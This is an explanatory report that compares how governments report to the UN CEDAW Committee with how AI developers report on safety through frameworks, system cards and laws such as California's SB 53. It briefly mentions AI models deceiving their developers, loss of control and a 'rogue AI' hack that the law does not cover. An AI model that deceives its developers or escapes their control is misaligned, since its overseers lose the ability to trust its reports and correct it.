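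| 8 November 2018 | Dutch government, follow-up report | An action plan with 13 measures, more money for labour inspectors, and a continued emphasis on information and awareness |
| 15 April 2019 | CEDAW Committee, letter | "Partially implemented": the plan has no stated goals or means of measuring its effect, and inspectors seem to focus on raising awareness |
| 8 July 2022 | Dutch government, state report | The same action plan, a 2018 awareness project, and checks on employers' policies during inspections |
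| 6 February 2026 | UN Geneva, summary of the hearing | Information for employers and employees, and places to go for advice |
| 27 February 2026 | CEDAW Committee, concluding observations | Discrimination is "widespread and persistent"; the government should inspect workplaces regularly and impose adequate penalties |

For nine years the Committee asked for enforcement and the government replied mostly with awareness campaigns. None of the Dutch passages on the subject gives the number of employers prosecuted or fined. The closest figure, in the 2018 report, is that 35 per cent of 4,259 discrimination complaints in 2017 concerned pregnancy. The Committee had already found the action plan insufficient in 2019, but someone who read only the 2022 report might think it was a new response.

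The new recommendation is stricter than the old one because regular inspections would find cases nobody had reported. But the Committee did not select it for follow-up this time, so the next formal check will come with the next full report, which has no due date.

After its recommendation on the Media Act was graded "not implemented" in 2019, the Committee asked for more information in the next report. The government replied in 2022 that there was "no need to amend the Media Act", because criminal law already banned discrimination. An expert said at the 2026 hearing that the Act had not been effective against stereotyping, but the new concluding observations do not mention it. The Committee may have accepted the government's argument or given up, but it does not explain which in the document. It would be better to mark every old recommendation as met, still open or withdrawn, which a reviewer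 of AI developers could easily do.

The cycle continued in The Hague after the Committee finished. The ministry wrote to parliament about the findings on 23 March, and the cabinet's formal response is dated 9 June, according to Staten-Generaal's *Vertaling CEDAW Concluding Observations 7th Session* (2026), a page on the Dutch parliament's website. The Dutch government's *Overzicht van het staand beleid in reactie op de Concluding Observations* lists each recommendation in a table with the responsible ministry and the current position. The title means "overview of existing policy", so the entries may not announce anything new.

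### What a company's publication lacks

A frontier developer's system card may contain far more technical detail than a state report, but the company chooses which questions it answers, whereas the Dutch government had to answer a list that the Committee wrote. No company has to send staff to a regular public hearing where outside experts can ask why it cut a safety team or dropped a policy. If a critic finds a fault in a system card, nobody has the job of asking two years later whether the company fixed it. An outside group could start keeping that record without the company's consent, by listing each criticism beside the company's answer and grading both the action and the explanation. The group could not force the company to reply, but readers could easily see which criticisms it had left unanswered. The group would need to keep the record for years, since Creamer and Simmons link repeated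 dialogue with the treaty bodies to lower levels of discrimination against women.

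## How candid the self-reports are

Researchers who scored governments' CEDAW reports found that the reports became more open about failures between 1982 and 2014. AI developers' safety frameworks scored poorly in a comparable exercise, mainly because their promises are vague. But both exercises scored documents, which a government or company can improve without changing anything else.

### Scoring state reports for candour

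Creamer and Simmons scored the state reports submitted under four human rights treaties: CEDAW, the conventions on torture and on the rights of the child, and the covenant on civil and political rights. Their data end in 2011 for torture and in 2014 for the other three. They gave three kinds of score:

- **Quality:** how willing the government was to admit shortcomings in its laws or practice, and to set out specific steps to fix them.
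- **Responsiveness:** how well the report dealt with the committee's previous criticism. A state's first report has no such score.
- **Data:** whether the report contained statistics on outcomes that the treaty covers.

In an earlier study of torture reports, Creamer and Simmons (2015), in *Ratification, Reporting, and Rights*, used this scale:

| What they scored | Lowest score | Highest score |
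|---|---|---|
| Implementation: laws, policies and programmes | 0: only positive information | 2: admits shortcomings fairly systematically |
| Compliance: what happens in practice | 0: does not mention it | 3: explicitly admits shortcomings in outcomes |
| Data | 0: no relevant statistics | 1: at least one relevant set of statistics |
| Responsiveness | 0: ignores the committee's concerns or mentions them in passing | 3: acknowledges them at length and develops programmes to meet them |

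The first three rows add up to a quality score out of 6. The 313 torture reports averaged 3.3 for quality, and the 197 that had a responsiveness score averaged 1.6 out of 3.

A government scores high on this scale by describing its own failures, so a high score is close to the opposite of a good human rights rating. A report that only quotes legislation earns no points in the first two rows, and Creamer and Simmons cite the United States as often filling its reports this way. The failures need not be grave. Admitting that prisoners get too little food counts, so even a government with a fairly good record has something to report.

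A government can earn points on the responsiveness scale for engaging with a concern even if it changes nothing. Scored on its own, the Dutch reply that there was "no need to amend the Media Act" would earn 2 out of 3, the score for acknowledging a concern but defending current policy. The CEDAW Committee had graded the government's action on the same recommendation "not implemented".

### The CEDAW trend, 1982 to 2014

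The earliest CEDAW reports admitted little, but Creamer and Simmons found that candour then improved systematically. Reports under the torture convention improved in the same way, while those on children's rights and on civil and political rights were a partial exception in the later years.

CEDAW reports also became more responsive to earlier criticism between 1991 and 2014, the years for which scores exist. The simplified reporting procedure strengthened this trend across the treaties in the 2010s. Part of that effect is automatic, because the procedure's questions refer to the earlier criticism.

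Almost every CEDAW report now contains statistics, whereas fewer than one in ten reports on civil and political rights did in 1990. But Creamer and Simmons concede in a footnote that "there is no way to know whether the data are accurate". A report would score a point for including data whichever of the two conflicting figures for Dutch pregnancy discrimination it cited.

The rise in candour also has less flattering explanations. In their work on torture reports, Creamer and Simmons raised three that could apply equally to CEDAW:

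- Governments may have learned what international officials want to hear.
- The states that keep reporting may be the more sincere ones, which would raise the average for later reports even if no individual government became more candid.
- The committee began to make specific recommendations instead of vague expressions of concern, and a specific recommendation is easier to answer.

The second explanation is incomplete, because first reports also improved. States submitting their first torture report in the 2000s were on average considerably more candid than states that did so in the treaty's early years. New members may have learned from other countries' reports. Clearer guidelines may also have helped, but they date from 2004, and much of the improvement came earlier.

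### Candour compared with conduct

If candid reports came from governments with good conduct, reviewers could roughly judge a government's conduct from its report. The 2015 study tested this for torture by comparing the report scores with a separate rating of whether each country practised torture frequently, occasionally or not at all.

Creamer and Simmons found no significant relationship between a country's torture rating and the quality of its reports. They had expected governments that complied with the treaty to write more thorough reports to draw attention to their good record. The estimated effect was 0.03 with a standard error of 0.23, so the data do not rule out a moderate link in either direction. The torture rating also did not predict whether a government submitted a report.

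In the first result, worse torture records were associated with more responsive reports, the opposite of what was expected. The association was no longer statistically significant once the model accounted for countries that had recently become democratic. Those countries were less likely than others to submit a report, but their reports were more candid and much more responsive.

Creamer and Simmons suggest that a new government may want to put its predecessor's abuses on record and make a clean break. If so, some of the most candid reports are about a previous government's abuses. A government deserves some credit for writing such a report, but the report is weak evidence of how willing that government will be to report abuses by its own police five years later.

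This evidence concerns torture, which governments have unusually strong reasons to hide, so the relationship may differ for CEDAW. Still, there is no good reason to assume that a candid CEDAW report comes from a country with less discrimination.

### What AI developers report

Developers report on themselves through several channels, some voluntary and some required by law. Besides its safety framework and system cards, Anthropic publishes risk reports that cover its models together.

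The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a questionnaire on how AI developers follow the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 agreed in 2023. It is the nearest thing to a common reporting form, because the companies that answer it cover the same broad subjects, including risk assessment, security and governance.

The main legal duties come from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's rules by signing its Code of Practice. Under the code they send their reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models.

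| Channel | Content | Timing | What the developer may withhold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework under the Seoul commitments | Thresholds, tests, safeguards and responses | No fixed schedule for updates | Details that would add to the risk, or whose commercial sensitivity outweighs the public benefit | Voluntary |
| System card | Tests and safeguards for one model | Usually at release | The developer decides, unless a law applies | Voluntary, but overlaps with legal duties |
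| Anthropic's risk report | Risks across its models, and changes to its policy | Periodic | Sensitive details, some of which outside reviewers can see | Company policy |
| OECD questionnaire | Risk assessment, security, governance and related subjects | No legal deadline | The developer decides how much detail to give | Voluntary, open since February 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | A framework, a report on each new model, summaries of risks from internal use, and serious incidents | Framework reviewed yearly; model report by release; internal-use summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule; incidents normally within 15 days | Trade secrets and details affecting cybersecurity, public safety or national security | In force since January 2026 |
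| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Incidents within 72 hours | Similar to California's | Enacted, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | A framework and a report on each model, sent to the AI Office | Model report normally by the time of release, with later updates | Very little from the AI Office; published summaries can leave out sensitive details | Signing is voluntary; the underlying duties have applied since August 2025 |

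Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states' laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. California is still developing its system. On 18 November 2026, the state released next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight, which the Governor of California announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

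California's rule on redactions is stricter than anything in CEDAW. A developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the full version for five years. A government can leave a subject out of its CEDAW report without comment, and the reader has to notice the gap, as the Committee did when the Dutch report omitted Aruba and Sint Maarten.

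SB 53 also bans large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they are carrying out their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. CEDAW has no equivalent rule. A company's lawyers will probably take the ban seriously, but they can respond by making the text either more accurate or less specific.

Readers also need to check which document the law applies to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, alongside its more comprehensive Responsible Scaling Policy. A regulator may not be able to enforce a promise made in the better-known document.

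The duty to report incidents has gaps too. Under SB 53, developers must report loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, although they must also report some cases of models deceiving them. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not cover a hack involving OpenAI. A developer can therefore meet every legal deadline without having to report an event that the public would want to know about.

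GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report first published by the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning behind the Californian law. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives government bodies powers to verify their claims. Disclosure should also give legislators better evidence for future rules. Selective reporting could therefore distort the next law as well as the public's view of a company.

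### Scoring twelve safety frameworks

In a study published in December 2025 and revised in March 2026, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI examined how much the frameworks commit the developers to. The study covers the twelve companies that had published frameworks after signing the Seoul commitments, and leaves out system cards and other research.

The study scores frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has a checklist, and the possible scores are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100 per cent. Firm promises, such as "we will", score higher than discretionary ones, such as "we may consider". One researcher initially scored three of the four areas and a second scored governance. Two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

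Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33. Cohere had the lowest, at 8 per cent, and the median was 18. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 per cent.

| Area | Median | Highest score | Best of every framework combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
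| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks, through security and other safeguards | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The last column shows scores for a hypothetical framework that copies the best-scoring passage on each criterion from any of the twelve. Its overall score would be 54 per cent, three times the median. The low marks are therefore only partly a result of measuring a young industry against nuclear power, since a company could do much better just by borrowing from its competitors.

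Stelling and colleagues call risk analysis the weakest area overall. Several individual gaps are worse:

- Nine of the twelve frameworks score zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet, and the other three score no more than 10 per cent.
- The median is 6 per cent for measures against losing control of a model. Developers mostly describe research they hope to do.
- Seven frameworks score zero on internal audit.
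- All twelve score zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

The last gap bears most directly on candour, because readers should treat an outside evaluation as part of the company's self-report if the company can edit or suppress it. A framework could close this gap with one sentence barring such changes. Many companies in other industries accept auditors whose conclusions they cannot rewrite.

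Some of the scores are out of date. The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and gave it 50 per cent on the criterion about halting development if safeguards fall short. Version 3.0 removed the unilateral commitment to pause, so Anthropic would probably score lower on that criterion now.

### One criterion, worked through

Criterion 2.1.1.1 requires a company's framework to state a risk tolerance, the most risk the company is willing to accept, for every type of risk the framework covers. A description in words is enough. The company could, for example, describe an attack it is determined to prevent or give a number of deaths.

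Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent. Stelling and colleagues first looked for a stated limit on risk and found that the company's framework links its capability thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm". The framework does not define "heightened" or "severe", so a reader cannot tell how much risk would be too much.

Reviewers checked whether Google DeepMind's framework covers every type of risk. For misalignment, the company calls its thresholds exploratory and declines to attach "explicit risk acceptance criteria" to them. For some other risks, the framework relies on a single phrase that it does not define.

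On the study's scale, a framework scores zero if it does not mention the subject, 10 per cent if it barely mentions it, and 25 per cent if it covers part of it in limited detail. The researchers chose 10 per cent. Another scorer might have chosen 25, and the researchers acknowledge that such boundaries involve judgement.

Two other companies gave better answers. Meta scored 75 per cent by listing catastrophic outcomes that it must strive to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. xAI, which scored 50 per cent, gave figures for misuse ("more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages") but set no limit for loss of control.

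Even Meta's answer leaves out the probability the company would accept. Stelling and colleagues give an example of a complete tolerance: less than a 1 per cent chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. A reviewer could ask for the company's own estimate of the risk and compare it with such a limit. No company scored above 10 per cent on the separate criterion requiring both severity and probability.

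Google DeepMind could raise its score on criterion 2.1.1.1 to Meta's level by adding a page of text, without running another test, strengthening a safeguard or delaying a model.

### Why a candid text is weak evidence of conduct

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can mislead in both directions. A company with strong internal practices might get a low score because it published a vague framework, perhaps to avoid the legal liability that detailed promises create. Another might write an impressive framework to improve its reputation and then ignore it. The researchers say that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits.

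xAI provides an example of the second problem. It released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, although its draft framework had promised to share evaluation results. The framework it published the following month scored 75 per cent for its commitment to disclose risk assessments, level with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The researchers scored the promise correctly by their own rules, but anyone wondering whether xAI would publish its next set of results would do better to look at what happened with the last one.

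The final framework also dropped specific capability thresholds from the draft. According to the study, Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded the draft thresholds.

Some companies can also make promises more easily than others. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top scorer is not one of the five companies that the study treats as leading in capabilities. One possible reason is that a company with weaker models does not expect to reach its own thresholds soon, so it can promise almost anything. Meta scores one point higher than Google DeepMind when only the frameworks count, but scorecards that also consider conduct and research rank Google DeepMind well above Meta.

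The torture study adds a problem that better drafting cannot solve. A government can truthfully admit to poor prison food and say nothing about beatings. The small admission makes the whole report look more honest. A coder who has only the report cannot penalise an omission she does not know about. An AI developer could likewise publish several pages on its model's tendency to flatter users and leave out a failed security test.

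A developer's admission that it missed a commitment is much better evidence than its assurance that it met one. When Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, readers had good reason to believe it, because the company had nothing obvious to gain by inventing the delay. They had less reason to conclude from the disclosure that every other test was on time.

### What candid texts are still good for

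A specific claim gives others something to contest. Creamer and Simmons make this point about statistics, which campaigners and other sceptics can check against their own. Similarly, if a system card reports a model's success rate on a named test rather than just "extensive testing", an outside laboratory may be able to repeat the test on the public version.

Specific wording also makes it easier to see when a company weakens a commitment. Between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind changed a threshold for automated AI research from "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" progress relative to 2020–2024 rates to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". For several actions, xAI changed "would" in its draft framework to "may" in the final version. Stelling and colleagues could lower both companies' scores because the earlier wording was precise enough to show the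 change, which would have gone unnoticed if the companies had been vague from the start.

Bad first reports can also lead to better ones. Creamer and Simmons describe an American law that made companies disclose whether their minerals came from mines controlled by armed groups in the Congo. Many early reports were useless, because companies typically claimed they could not tell who controlled the mines. But the reporting duty exposed this missing information, and some companies then began to trace their supplies, while outside auditors learned to certify mines as conflict-free.

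Scoring developers' system cards and risk reports, rather than their frameworks, would parallel the CEDAW research more closely. The 2015 scale needs little adaptation. A coder could ask whether the company admits that a promised safeguard was missing, whether it admits that a safeguard failed in use, and whether it gives test results that a reader could compare with the previous model's.

Responsiveness would be harder to score because developers have no official list of past criticisms to answer. A coder could start with METR's published review of Anthropic's risk report and check whether Anthropic's next report addresses each objection. For most other developers, someone would first have to write the objections down.

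## Late reports and reports left waiting

A CEDAW report is overdue if the government has missed its due date, and pending if the government has submitted it but the Committee has not yet reviewed it. Governments are to blame for overdue reports, but pending reports build up because the Committee has too little time to meet.

According to official figures, governments have almost caught up on their late reports since 2017, while the Committee has a backlog of about two years of reviews. Part of the governments' improvement, though, comes from how the UN sets due dates.

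### The figures since 2000

| Date | Overdue | Pending |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | At least 105 reports | – |
| 1 March 2017 | 51 reports | – |
| 31 December 2017 | 49 reports | – |
| 31 December 2023 | 8 reports | – |
| May 2025 | 10 states | 33 reports |
| November 2026 | – | 31 reports |

The first row comes from a 2000 United Nations paper for the Committee. It lists 39 states that had each missed two reports and nine that had each missed three, a total of 105 missing reports, not counting the other states in the paper. At that time, a new report fell due every four years regardless of any delay, even one the Committee had caused, so a government could owe its next report while its last one was still waiting for review.

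The next three rows are official counts. In the United Nations' *Compliance by States parties with their reporting obligations* (2017), five of the 51 overdue reports were first reports, and four of those were more than ten years late. The United Nations' *Compliance by States parties with their reporting obligations* (2018) shows little change by the end of 2017. By the end of 2023, no first report was overdue and only 4 per cent of states had an overdue periodic report, according to the United Nations' *Respect par les États parties de leurs obligations* (2024).

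IWRAW Asia Pacific's *Beyond the UN's walls* gives the May 2025 figures and attributes them to the UN human rights office. Its count of ten overdue states is plausible, given the official count of eight overdue reports 17 months earlier. The latest figure comes from *UNGA81* (2026), in which the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), an NGO, summarises what the treaty bodies' chairs told the General Assembly.

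The official notes can mislead readers in two ways. The overdue count excludes reports that have arrived, even if they arrived three years late. In the 2018 note, "pending" sometimes refers to reports that governments have not submitted.

### Why so few reports count as overdue

The number of overdue CEDAW reports fell from 49 to eight, which looks like a success, but most of the other human rights treaties saw no such fall. The table gives overdue reports as a share of the states bound by each treaty, using figures from the 2018 and 2024 notes. The last column shows whether the simplified reporting procedure was the default by the end of 2023.

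| Treaty | End of 2017 | End of 2023 | Simplified procedure the default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEDAW | 26% | 4% | Yes |
| Civil and political rights | 39% | 12% | Yes |
| Migrant workers | 18% | 14% | Yes |
| Racial discrimination | 49% | 46% | No |
| Torture | 45% | 47% | No |
| Economic, social and cultural rights | 41% | 47% | No |
| Rights of the child | 27% | 32% | No, only from January 2024 |

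The share fell under all three treaties where the simplified procedure had become the default, and rose or barely changed under the other four. Perhaps governments find it easier to answer a list of questions than to write a report from scratch. But the procedure also changes due dates, and the United Nations warns that this can distort the count.

The second explanation probably matters more. At the June 2026 meeting of committee chairs, a United Nations official said that the number of reports reaching the treaty bodies had fallen severely since 2019, including those under the simplified procedure. The official conceded that the procedure had arguably failed in its aim of generating more reports. The CEDAW Committee in particular was still waiting for "a huge amount of reports" that it had requested through its lists of questions. (The only record of these remarks is an automatic transcript,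 so its exact figures need some caution.)

By a rough calculation, the Committee received about nine new reports a year between May 2025 and November 2026. If all 189 states reported every four years, it would receive about 47. The Committee reviewed seven states in mid-2025 and eight in February 2026, but the number of pending reports fell by only two over the 18 months, so about 13 new ones must have arrived. UN Geneva names seven of them, including those of Bangladesh, Egypt and Russia.

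So governments are submitting about a fifth of the reports that a four-year cycle requires, yet only ten states count as overdue. Both figures can be right if most of the other states have no current due date. The Netherlands, for example, had no overdue reports under any treaty at the end of 2023, when its 2022 CEDAW report had been waiting for almost 18 months. It now cannot become overdue until the Committee sets a date for its next report.

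This makes the overdue count a poor measure of whether states are being held to the treaty's timetable. The number of years since each state's last review would be a better measure because it doesn't depend on anyone setting a due date.

### Unpaid dues and cancelled sessions

The Committee's immediate problem is unpaid UN contributions. In a February 2026 statement reported by the Pacific news service PINA, the Committee blamed the funding crisis on governments that fail to pay in full and on time. It also supported changing financial rules that make the UN give member states back money it never received.

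One committee chair told the June 2026 meeting that two countries account for 42 per cent of the regular budget, so a late payment by either could disrupt the whole system. The General Assembly amended a longstanding rule on 30 June to ease the cash shortage, but severe funding problems remained, according to Human Rights Watch's *United Nations Funding Crisis and Human Rights* (2026).

The Committee normally plans three sessions a year. It lost its October 2025 session, and the eight states due for review had to wait until February 2026. IWRAW Asia Pacific reports that it also lost its summer 2026 session. The June 2025 session was in doubt until less than a month before it began, which left NGOs about three weeks to arrange travel.

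Estimates of the damage across all the treaty bodies vary somewhat:

- **2025:** UN Geneva reported a loss of more than 30 per cent of meeting time, while the official at the June 2026 meeting put it at 40. The lost time postponed 39 state reviews, according to ISHR's *UN80*.
- **2026:** The June estimate was 43 per cent, and ISHR put it at approximately 40 in November, with 51 state reviews postponed. The CEDAW Committee lost more than a third of its time and had held only eight dialogues.

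The UN spreads the cuts evenly, so each committee gets about 60 per cent of the time it needs under the UN's formula.

The shortage began before the current crisis. In 2014 the General Assembly adopted a formula that raised the treaty bodies' combined meeting time from about 70 weeks a year to about 92. According to the June presentation, staffing matched the extra time only in the first few years. From 2018 the committees were entitled to more weeks than their staff could support, and the gap grew.

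### How fewer reports lead to less time

Under the formula, a committee's meeting time depends on how many reports it received over the previous four years, not on how many states have joined the treaty. It gets one week for every 2.5 reports, one week for every 23 individual complaints, and two weeks a year for other work.

This rule makes sense while reports arrive on schedule, because it avoids paying for hearings with nothing to discuss, but it works badly when they don't. If the CEDAW Committee goes on receiving nine reports a year, the formula would give it less than four weeks for state reviews, compared with 19 weeks if every state reported on time. Reports would then wait longer, and governments would have less reason to submit them. The United Nations official asked why a government would submit a report knowing that it would wait four or five years.

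Haidar, the Committee's chair, described the opposite problem at the same meeting, calling it a vicious circle. If members work hard on lists of questions, more reports come in, but there are not enough staff to hold more hearings. Either way, governments as a group benefit from reporting less, because a committee that receives few reports loses time it could have used to press them.

CEDAW itself also limits the Committee's meeting time, as a 1994 United Nations paper points out. Article 20 says the Committee "shall normally meet for a period of not more than two weeks ...", though the General Assembly has allowed longer meetings. An amendment adopted in 1995 would remove the limit, but 126 states must accept it and only 83 had done so as of February 2026, according to UN Geneva.

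### How long a full round takes

To review 189 states every four years, the Committee would have to hold about 47 reviews a year. At the UN's target of 2.5 reviews a week, that would take about 19 weeks of hearings. The February 2026 session covered eight states in three weeks, slightly faster than the target, so the members are not working slowly. Holding 47 reviews a year would take about six such sessions.

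| Meeting time | Reviews a year | Years to review every state once |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks a year, the treaty's normal limit | 5 | 38 |
| One session of eight states, as in 2026 up to November | 8 | 24 |
| Two sessions of eight | 16 | 12 |
| Three sessions of eight | 24 | 8 |
| 19 weeks of hearings | 47 | 4 |

The row for two sessions is the most realistic. The CCPR Centre's *Overview of the 144th session of the Human Rights Committee* (2025) reports that the UN has told the treaty bodies to expect two sessions a year instead of three. At that rate, the Committee would take almost two years to clear the 31 pending reports, even if no new ones arrived. At its 2026 pace, it would take almost four years.

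The UN secretariat's estimates are longer. Dividing the number of states bound by each treaty by the committee's actual meeting time, it got 10 to 22 years, with an average of about 18. It is unclear from the transcript which figure is CEDAW's. An earlier simulation, based on meeting time in 2024, gave an average of 12 years. The table's figure of 12 for CEDAW is fairly optimistic because it assumes that both sessions take place and that each covers eight states.

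Even with three full sessions a year, the Committee would need eight years to review every state once. The chairs of the treaty bodies want to adopt the same interval as a predictable schedule, a proposal covered in a 2024 United Nations report on the treaty bodies. Even before the UN ran short of cash, the Committee could keep to the four-year cycle in Article 18 only if many states failed to report, so late reporting had obscured how little capacity it had.

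### Combined reports and reviews without a report

Letting a late government combine its missing reports is sensible, because three separate accounts of the same twelve years would add little, and combining them clears the backlog quickly. But the government faces one hearing instead of three, so the Committee loses two chances to check what happened to its earlier recommendations. The committee on racial discrimination has in effect made this normal. Its treaty requires a report every two years, but states may merge two reports, so the United Nations describes the real interval as four years.

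The stronger remedy is to review a state that has not reported at all. If a committee could not do this, a government could avoid criticism by staying silent. The committee can base its review on its previous findings, NGO submissions and other UN documents. The prospect of being discussed in its absence may also persuade a government to submit a report.

Committees hardly ever review a state without a report. Across all the treaty bodies, only one state was reviewed this way in 2024 and 2025 combined, according to the June presentation. The backlog is probably the reason. To review a state that hasn't reported, a committee with 31 reports waiting would have to delay one that has, and the review would rest on thinner evidence. The chairs' eight-year schedule would solve this by giving each state a fixed turn, but only if committees go ahead when no report comes.

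The committee on racial discrimination now offers the simplified procedure only to states with long overdue reports, as an incentive to submit them, but governments that reported on time feel penalised. A trial that the disability committee began in March 2026 looks more promising. When one of the least developed countries or a small island state submits its first report, the committee schedules the hearing straight away and skips the written questions.

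### Who missed the Seoul deadline

The Seoul signatories were due to publish their safety frameworks by the next AI summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Twenty companies had signed by then. In December 2025, METR counted twelve with frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

Eight signatories are missing from that list. Six signed at the summit: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI. The other two, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined later. SaferAI's scoring study covered the same twelve companies as METR did.

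xAI is a borderline case. It published a draft in time for the summit and said that it would release a revised version within three months. The final framework appeared in August 2025, about three months after that second deadline. A strict reviewer would have marked xAI as late from February, and a lenient one from May.

A company missing from METR's count may still have published a policy. Some companies have general policies on responsible AI, and someone has to decide whether such a policy meets the Seoul promise of a framework with thresholds for severe risks. The UN secretariat makes the equivalent decision for states and publishes the names of those with overdue reports. For AI companies, outside groups keep the lists and choose their own criteria. Mistral has since signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it may have to send the AI Office a framework that the public has not seen.

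A list of overdue frameworks would be easy to produce, since it would need only one page with twenty names, the date of each framework and a short explanation of any doubtful decision. It would be more reliable than the UN's overdue count as long as the deadline stayed fixed.

### System cards that came after the model

Developers have also released models before publishing the documents that describe their safety tests. The table shows four examples from 2025.

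| Model or product | Release | System card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February | 25 February | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April | 22 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None | – |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | 42 days |

Google said it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card in March because the release was experimental, and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. The card appeared before then, but members of the public were already using the model, and any danger the tests were meant to detect does not depend on what the company calls the release. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need a separate card because it was not a frontier model.

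These disputes resemble the one over CEDAW due dates. Google could deny being late by choosing which release counted, and OpenAI could deny it by deciding that no document was due. California's SB 53 has since reduced this freedom by requiring developers to publish a model report by the time of release, though they can still argue about what counts as a new model.

Three weeks is much shorter than the three and a half years the Dutch report spent waiting, but a delay matters more for a system card. A country's employment law changes slowly, so a late report about it is still mostly accurate, whereas a developer may replace a model within months. Outsiders also know least about what a model can do in the first weeks after release, so its system card should be due at release.

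### The workload of reviewing every release

A body that reviewed every frontier release could easily end up with a backlog like the Committee's. If each of the twelve companies with a framework released four significant models or upgrades a year, the body would have 48 reviews to do annually. CEDAW's four-year cycle requires almost exactly the same number each year, so at the UN's pace the body would also need 19 weeks of hearings a year.

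The UN's staffing formula suggests that this would be affordable. It allows 15 weeks of one mid-level official's time for each week of state reviews, or six weeks per state. Forty-eight reviews would need 288 weeks of work, which six or seven full-time staff could do in a year.

That is almost certainly too low for AI. METR's review of one section of Anthropic's risk report is a more realistic guide, although it is a single case. METR published it on 5 November, roughly two to three months after the report came out. Its staff presumably did not work on it all that time, but they covered only one of the report's risks. If a full review takes a team ten weeks, one team could complete five a year, and 48 releases would need about ten teams.

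The findings would still come late. A company that releases a model every 13 weeks would receive the review of each model about three weeks before releasing the next.

A yearly review of each company, covering all the models it has in use, would be more practical. At ten weeks each, twelve reviews would need three teams. Anthropic's risk reports would already suit this approach. The reviewers could add a review when a company announced that a model had crossed one of its thresholds, much as the Committee can ask a state for an exceptional report between its regular ones.

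The budget should depend on the number of companies rather than the number of documents they submit, because otherwise a developer could weaken the reviewers by publishing less. Companies would have to pay any fees before the year began, so that they could not cancel a review by withholding the money. The review should go ahead on schedule even if the company has not submitted a report. This would be easier than reviewing a state without its report, since reviewers can read the company's framework and test its public models without its help.

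## Shadow reports, on states and on AI developers

NGOs can give the CEDAW Committee evidence that did not come from the government, and the Committee can turn it into questions that the government has to face in public. AI developers also have outside critics, some of them very thorough, but these critics work mostly from documents the companies published, and no company has to answer them.

### How an NGO takes part in a review

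An NGO starts by sending a written report. *93rd CEDAW Session*, IWRAW Asia Pacific's guide for participants, lists a limit of 3,300 words including footnotes, or 6,600 for a coalition, for the session planned for October 2026. Reports were due on 4 September, a month before the session. The higher limit is a weak incentive to work together, because three NGOs writing separately would get 9,900 words between them.

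NGOs can also submit a report earlier, before the Committee draws up its list of issues. IWRAW Asia Pacific advises NGOs that do this to use their second report to address the Committee's questions and fill gaps in the state report.

The table shows the planned timetable for an NGO from Kenya, one of the eight countries on the agenda.

| Date in 2026 | What the NGO could do |
|---|---|
| 4 September | Submit its shadow report by the deadline |
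| Sunday 4 October | Meet the other NGOs to plan their statements |
| Monday 5 October | Speak at a public meeting with the Committee, sharing ten minutes with every other NGO from Kenya |
| Wednesday 7 October | Brief Committee members privately over lunch |
| Thursday 8 October | Watch the constructive dialogue |

IWRAW Asia Pacific's guide *Participation in the CEDAW Reporting Process* (2010, updated 2015) recommends a joint statement read by two speakers, because the ten minutes are for the whole country. Government representatives may watch the public meeting but cannot respond until the hearing. The lunch briefing is private and lasts an hour at most. NGOs share the cost of the refreshments and should budget for about ten of the Committee's 23 members.

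NGOs cannot speak during the constructive dialogue, but they can approach Committee members in the breaks, for instance to tell them whether the government's answers were frank. Afterwards, they can give the member responsible for their country a list of recommendations they want the Committee to make.

IWRAW Asia Pacific has supported NGOs in this process since 1997. It runs the Sunday meeting, trains newcomers, helps book rooms and can read out a statement for a group that cannot attend. This help probably matters as much as the formal right to take part, because a local women's shelter may know a lot about how the police treat its residents but nothing about UN procedure.

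### From an outsider's claim to a finding

The public record rarely shows what happened to a particular NGO's claim, because CEDAW Committee members usually don't say which NGO a claim came from. It is easier to follow claims by a national human rights institution, a state body with a legal mandate to protect and promote human rights. The Committee lets institutions with the highest international accreditation speak during the constructive dialogue.

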